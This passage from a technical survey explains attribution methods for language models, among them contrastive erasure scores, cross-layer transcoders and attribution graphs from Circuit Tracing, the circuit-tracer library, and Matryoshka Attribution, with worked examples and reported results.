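Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the new response would contradict the original one. On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL's edits led to contradictions in 75–85% of cases, compared with 12–15% for the baseline. CELL had two advantages. It searched for contradictions with the same kind of classifier that judged the results, and it could try many edits while the baseline made only one. Some of the contradictions could also be due to random sampling, since we don't know how often the model contradicts itself when it answers the unedited prompt twice.

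The contradiction score reduces the mixing because it doesn't count a rewording of the same answer as a change. The helpfulness score doesn't reduce it, since a response can become less helpful by being wrong, vague or too short.

### This answer rather than that one

We can also contrast two complete answers by attributing the difference between their log-probabilities. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses this difference to test whether a model gives a correct statement a higher probability than a false one. If the answers begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel exactly. For "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon", this leaves mostly a contrast between two tokens.

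An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the wording differs too. A user asks whether a drug is safe for children, and the prompt contains a trial result and an instruction to answer in one word. The model has an 80% probability of saying yes and, independently, a 90% probability of keeping to one word. Removing the trial result lowers the first probability to 20%, and removing the instruction lowers the second to 10%. The table gives the erasure scores.

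| Attributed score | Instruction | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Yes." | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| "Yes.", not "No." | 0 | 2.77 |
| "Yes.", not "No, it isn't." | 4.39 | 2.77 |
| Any yes, not any no | 0 | 2.77 |

The contrast with "No." isolates the trial result, but the contrast with "No, it isn't." gives the instruction the higher score, even though the instruction is irrelevant to the drug's safety. Contrasting whole answers therefore has the same problem as contrasting tokens, and a longer foil has more ways to differ from the target.

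Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens doesn't solve this. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) averages to reduce the advantage of short answers. But if two answers of different lengths share their opening words, averaging gives those words different weights in each answer, so they no longer cancel.

Comparing only the tokens "Yes" and "No" would work in this example because the model's first word gives its answer. *Layer of Truth* uses the first token in part of its analysis for this reason. The comparison fails when the possible answers start with the same word, as in "It is safe" and "It isn't safe", or when the model reasons at length before answering.

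The method in the last row of the table avoids the problem by grouping answers by meaning, as we grouped tokens by their endings. We can't add up the probabilities of every possible way to say yes, but a classifier can label the responses the model generates. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces functions that turn a generated text into a number, which standard methods can then attribute to the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests its explanations partly with a score of this kind, which measures how strongly a new response supports or contradicts the original sentence.

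Such a map can be no more accurate than the classifier it relies on. Scoring 20 prompt sentences by erasure, with 50 responses for each erasure and 50 for the full prompt, takes 1,050 responses. Even then, a share of about 80% yes answers has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the map would miss any sentence with a small effect.

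## Separating the evidence by features inside the model

The remedies so far change which output, or comparison between outputs, the scores explain. Another approach keeps the chosen token as the target but splits each input word's influence according to the route it takes through the model.

In "Katherine can't help herself", the name is evidence that the pronoun should be both feminine and singular. Suppose that "Katherine" activates two internal features, one for women's names and one for single people, and that each raises certain logits.

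| Path from "Katherine" | herself | himself | themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "woman's name" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Through "one person" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **0** |

An ordinary heatmap for "herself" gives "Katherine" a score of 5. A contrast with "himself" isolates the 3 that comes from gender. A contrast with "themselves" gives 5 again, because the two pronouns differ in both gender and number, but the paths still show that 3 comes from gender and 2 from number. To draw such a table for a real model, we need to find its features.

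### Replacing the feed-forward steps

The neurons in a model's feed-forward steps often respond to many unrelated concepts, so paths through them are hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward steps using features that are easier to interpret.

Each feature reads the model's internal vector at one layer, $x^\ell$, and helps to reconstruct the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

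$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ lists the features' activations and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction and penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once.

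The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model with features in place of its feed-forward steps. Its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original gave the right token a probability of 80% or more. This match rate is too low for explaining individual outputs, so they make further corrections for each prompt.

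### Building the graph for one prompt

The corrected version adds back whatever the features failed to reconstruct. It also fixes the attention weights and the rescaling factors in the model's normalisation steps at the values from the original run. It then reproduces the original logits exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, it contributes

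$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The contributions a feature receives from earlier nodes add up to its input before the threshold. The nodes in the resulting attribution graph are input tokens, active features, output tokens, and "error nodes", which represent the part of the model's computation that the features miss.

*Circuit Tracing* creates nodes for the most probable output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of 10. In the cases studied, this usually took fewer than three tokens. In our toy example, "barking", "crying" and "walking" would get nodes, but "bark" would not. The graph could show that "from" supports all three "-ing" verbs, but not that it helped to exclude "bark".

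An output node can represent a raw logit or that logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. As in the toy vocabulary of 104 tokens, subtracting the average cancels whatever raises every logit equally but barely changes the evidence for the "-ing" ending.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the connections, rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1, and sum the influence along all paths with the same series that CAGE uses for whole responses. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output tokens, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten.

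Pruning doesn't favour features that distinguish one output token from another, so it can remove such a feature while keeping a stronger one that supports every candidate.

### Two routes to "basketball"

One of the published examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model continued with "basketball" with a probability of 65%. The graph has two main routes:

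| Input words | Features | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| "plays", "sport" | Sports in general, and naming a sport | Raises "basketball", "football" and other sports |
| "Michael Jordan" | Michael Jordan and other celebrities, then basketball | Raises "basketball" and lowers "football" |

A heatmap for the output "basketball" could highlight "sport" and "Jordan" equally strongly. The graph shows that "sport" mainly explains why the model named a sport, while "Jordan" mainly explains why it chose basketball.

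Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by suppressing their features. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly changed the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as we would expect if the routes are largely separate.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a Spanish version of this example with Gemma-2 2B. The prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" leads to "baloncesto", and the graph has separate features for basketball and for Spanish text. When they reversed the Spanish features and doubled their strength, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball. They show only one sampled continuation, but it illustrates well how a word's language can be separated from its meaning.

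Their library's graph for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" also includes a feature that seems to respond at the end of plural subjects. A path through this feature could show that "keys" supports a plural verb, separately from the evidence that a verb should come next.

### Contrasting two output tokens in the graph

Even with labelled paths, a graph that explains only the logit of "basketball" doesn't reveal how much each path also supports "football". We can combine the graph with the logit difference used in contrastive attribution. A feature's direct contribution to the difference between target $t$ and foil $f$ is

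$$a_s\,(w_{s \to t} - w_{s \to f})$$

Suppose the sports features add 3 to both logits, while the basketball features add 2 to "basketball" and subtract 1 from "football". The sports features contribute 0 to the difference between the "basketball" and "football" logits, and the basketball features contribute 3. The contrast removes the shared path, and the graph shows how the input produced the remaining evidence.

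In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that supports this (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna and colleagues describe it in a November 2025 paper. The library attributes the most probable logits by default, but users can choose another function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. A later release includes a demonstration of attributing chosen logits or directions. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from five organisations have collaborated on replications and extensions of the method.

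### Directions for number, tense and gender

Attributing a direction is useful when we care about a grammatical property rather than a particular pair of tokens. Park and colleagues, in their account of linear representation, define such directions by the differences between paired output words. For grammatical number, the pairs could be "was" and "were", "is" and "are", and "has" and "have".

As with any two tokens, the log-odds of "were" against "was" are $h \cdot (u_{were} - u_{was})$. If the difference vectors for all pairs of plural and singular verb forms are positive multiples of one vector $g$, then the preference for the plural in every pair depends on the hidden state only through $h \cdot g$. Attributing $h \cdot g$ would therefore show the evidence for plural verbs in general. We could build similar directions for tense from "is" and "was", and for gender from "himself" and "herself".

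A direction could also help label features. If feature $s$ adds a vector $d_s$ to the final hidden state for each unit of activation, its direct contribution to grammatical number is $a_s\, d_s \cdot g$. A large positive value means the feature favours plural verbs, whatever label a person might give it after reading examples.

In practice, the differences are only roughly parallel, and directions for different properties need not be exactly at right angles. Suppose the directions for tense and number have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. A feature that adds 5 along the tense direction then also adds 1 along the number direction. The score of 1 would be correct, since the feature does change the odds of "were" against "was", but the scores would not fully separate tense from number. The approach also needs a list of pairs that differ in one property, which is easy to write for grammar but not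 for whatever makes barking typical of dogs.

Huang and Hahn tried to find separate parts of the hidden state without any word pairs. They reason that a variable can have only one value at a time, so if the subject is "Alice", it can't also be "Bob". A model could therefore store all the possible subjects in one part of the hidden state and independent information in another. Their method rotates the hidden state and divides it so that, within each part, the vectors from different texts lie close to their nearest neighbours.

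They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using mechanisms that earlier research had identified. Changing one piece of information should affect mainly one part. Their division averaged 0.71 on a measure of this concentration (higher is better), compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random division. Four of the five tests came from a task about repeated names, so they don't show that tense or number has its own part. One advantage over a feature graph is that the division is the same for every prompt, whereas different prompts activate different features.

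### Influence that the graph misses

Error nodes have no incoming connections, so their influence can't be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a "replacement score", the share of influence on the output that can be traced through the graph to input tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the score was 0.61. The other 39% of the influence can be traced back only as far as error nodes. It must have come from the prompt too, but the graph doesn't show from which words.

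The same graph scored 0.80 on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the two scores were 0.37 and 0.78. A request for malware written in scrambled letters was a harder case. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain why the model refused.

Another gap is that the graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why attention moves it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show how "Aunt" lets the model find the right name. Erasing "Aunt" and rerunning the model could reveal its influence, because the attention weights could then change.

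For the same reason, a graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In our own example, a graph could also miss how the effect of "from" depends on "stop" if that dependence works through attention. Hanna and colleagues note that newer methods add features intended to explain attention.

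The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead the model to decline to answer. To find inactive features like these, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Explaining why a model didn't write the foil may similarly require a second prompt that activates the features supporting the foil.

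### How well the paths predict interventions

The graph describes a version of the model with features substituted in, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the graphs for 20 prompts by switching off each feature individually and measuring the effects on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over several layers.

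Some agreement between the graph and interventions on the model is guaranteed because, with the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from how the graph is built. The informative tests check indirect effects, such as whether suppressing a feature for "Digital" also weakens the later features that spell out an acronym. Researchers often have to reverse features rather than just switch them off to change the output. A change produced this way shows that the features can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed in the original run.

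### Labels and groups made by hand

Researchers have to label features themselves, by reading texts that activate them and looking at the output tokens they promote. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on text examples, they mislabeled some features used for addition, even though these features can be checked on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected one input ending in 6 and the other ending in 9.

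Features can also be too specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no single feature was active for all of them. There may also be no general feature for "-ing" verbs, only many narrower ones that each cover certain contexts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features by hand. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

Grouping features poses the same problem as grouping output tokens. If an analyst puts a feature for "-ing" verbs and a feature for things dogs do into one group, the graph again mixes the two decisions. Tan and colleagues' traces between layers don't require feature labels because their nodes are whole hidden states, but each hidden state can contain several kinds of evidence.

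### The cost of long prompts

The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of connections between them grows with the square of that length. At 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt reaches *circuit-tracer*'s default limit of 7,500 features. At the same rate, the long agent prompts in Tan and colleagues' study would have over a million active features on average. A tool can start from the output and follow only the most influential features, but this leaves more of the computation unexplained.

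The features also take a lot of computing to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a graphics card for AI work, for 2 million features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for 5 million features in the 9-billion-parameter version. Using public transcoders avoids this training, but only some models have them.

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For one acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score (the lenient measure) of 0.70. Raising the score to 0.87 required 236 nodes. The explanation of a single token can therefore take a long time to read.

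### Matryoshka attribution

Pruning relies on the graph's own estimate of which components matter. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) instead learns a ranking of components by intervening on the model. The components can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks, individual neurons or features.

The method uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ and keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components as they are in the first prompt. It moves the others towards their values from the second prompt. To do this smoothly, it gives a component with score $s_H$ the weight

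$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. A weight of 1 keeps the component's normal behaviour and a weight of 0 replaces it with the value from the second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the first prompt's answer. Because $k$ varies, the method learns one ranking for all sizes, with each smaller set nested inside the larger ones like Russian dolls.

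Arora and colleagues evaluated the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark already uses a contrast, the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. It keeps only the highest-ranked components and measures how much of the original difference they restore, where 0 means none and 1 means all. The final score is the area under the curve that plots this measure against the share of components kept, up to 100%.

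Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the official hidden test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In Arora and colleagues' own tests, it also significantly outperformed Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP and direct replacement of one component at a time.

The size of the lead is hard to interpret. Selected components that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every set size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often produced a much stronger preference than the full model, probably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose the answer. The method also trains on the logit difference that the benchmark measures, whereas gradient methods only estimate each component's effect on it.

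Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference has no upper limit and that the benchmark gives little weight to small sets of components. They add a measure that gives small sets more weight and counts how often a set still ranks the right answer above the alternative. On this measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and came close behind for others.

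They didn't compare Matryoshka attribution with attribution graphs, which serve a different purpose. Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking of features from many prompt pairs, while a graph traces the evidence in a single prompt. A high rank shows that a feature helps preserve an answer, but someone must still work out whether the feature represents the verb's ending, the subject's number or something else.
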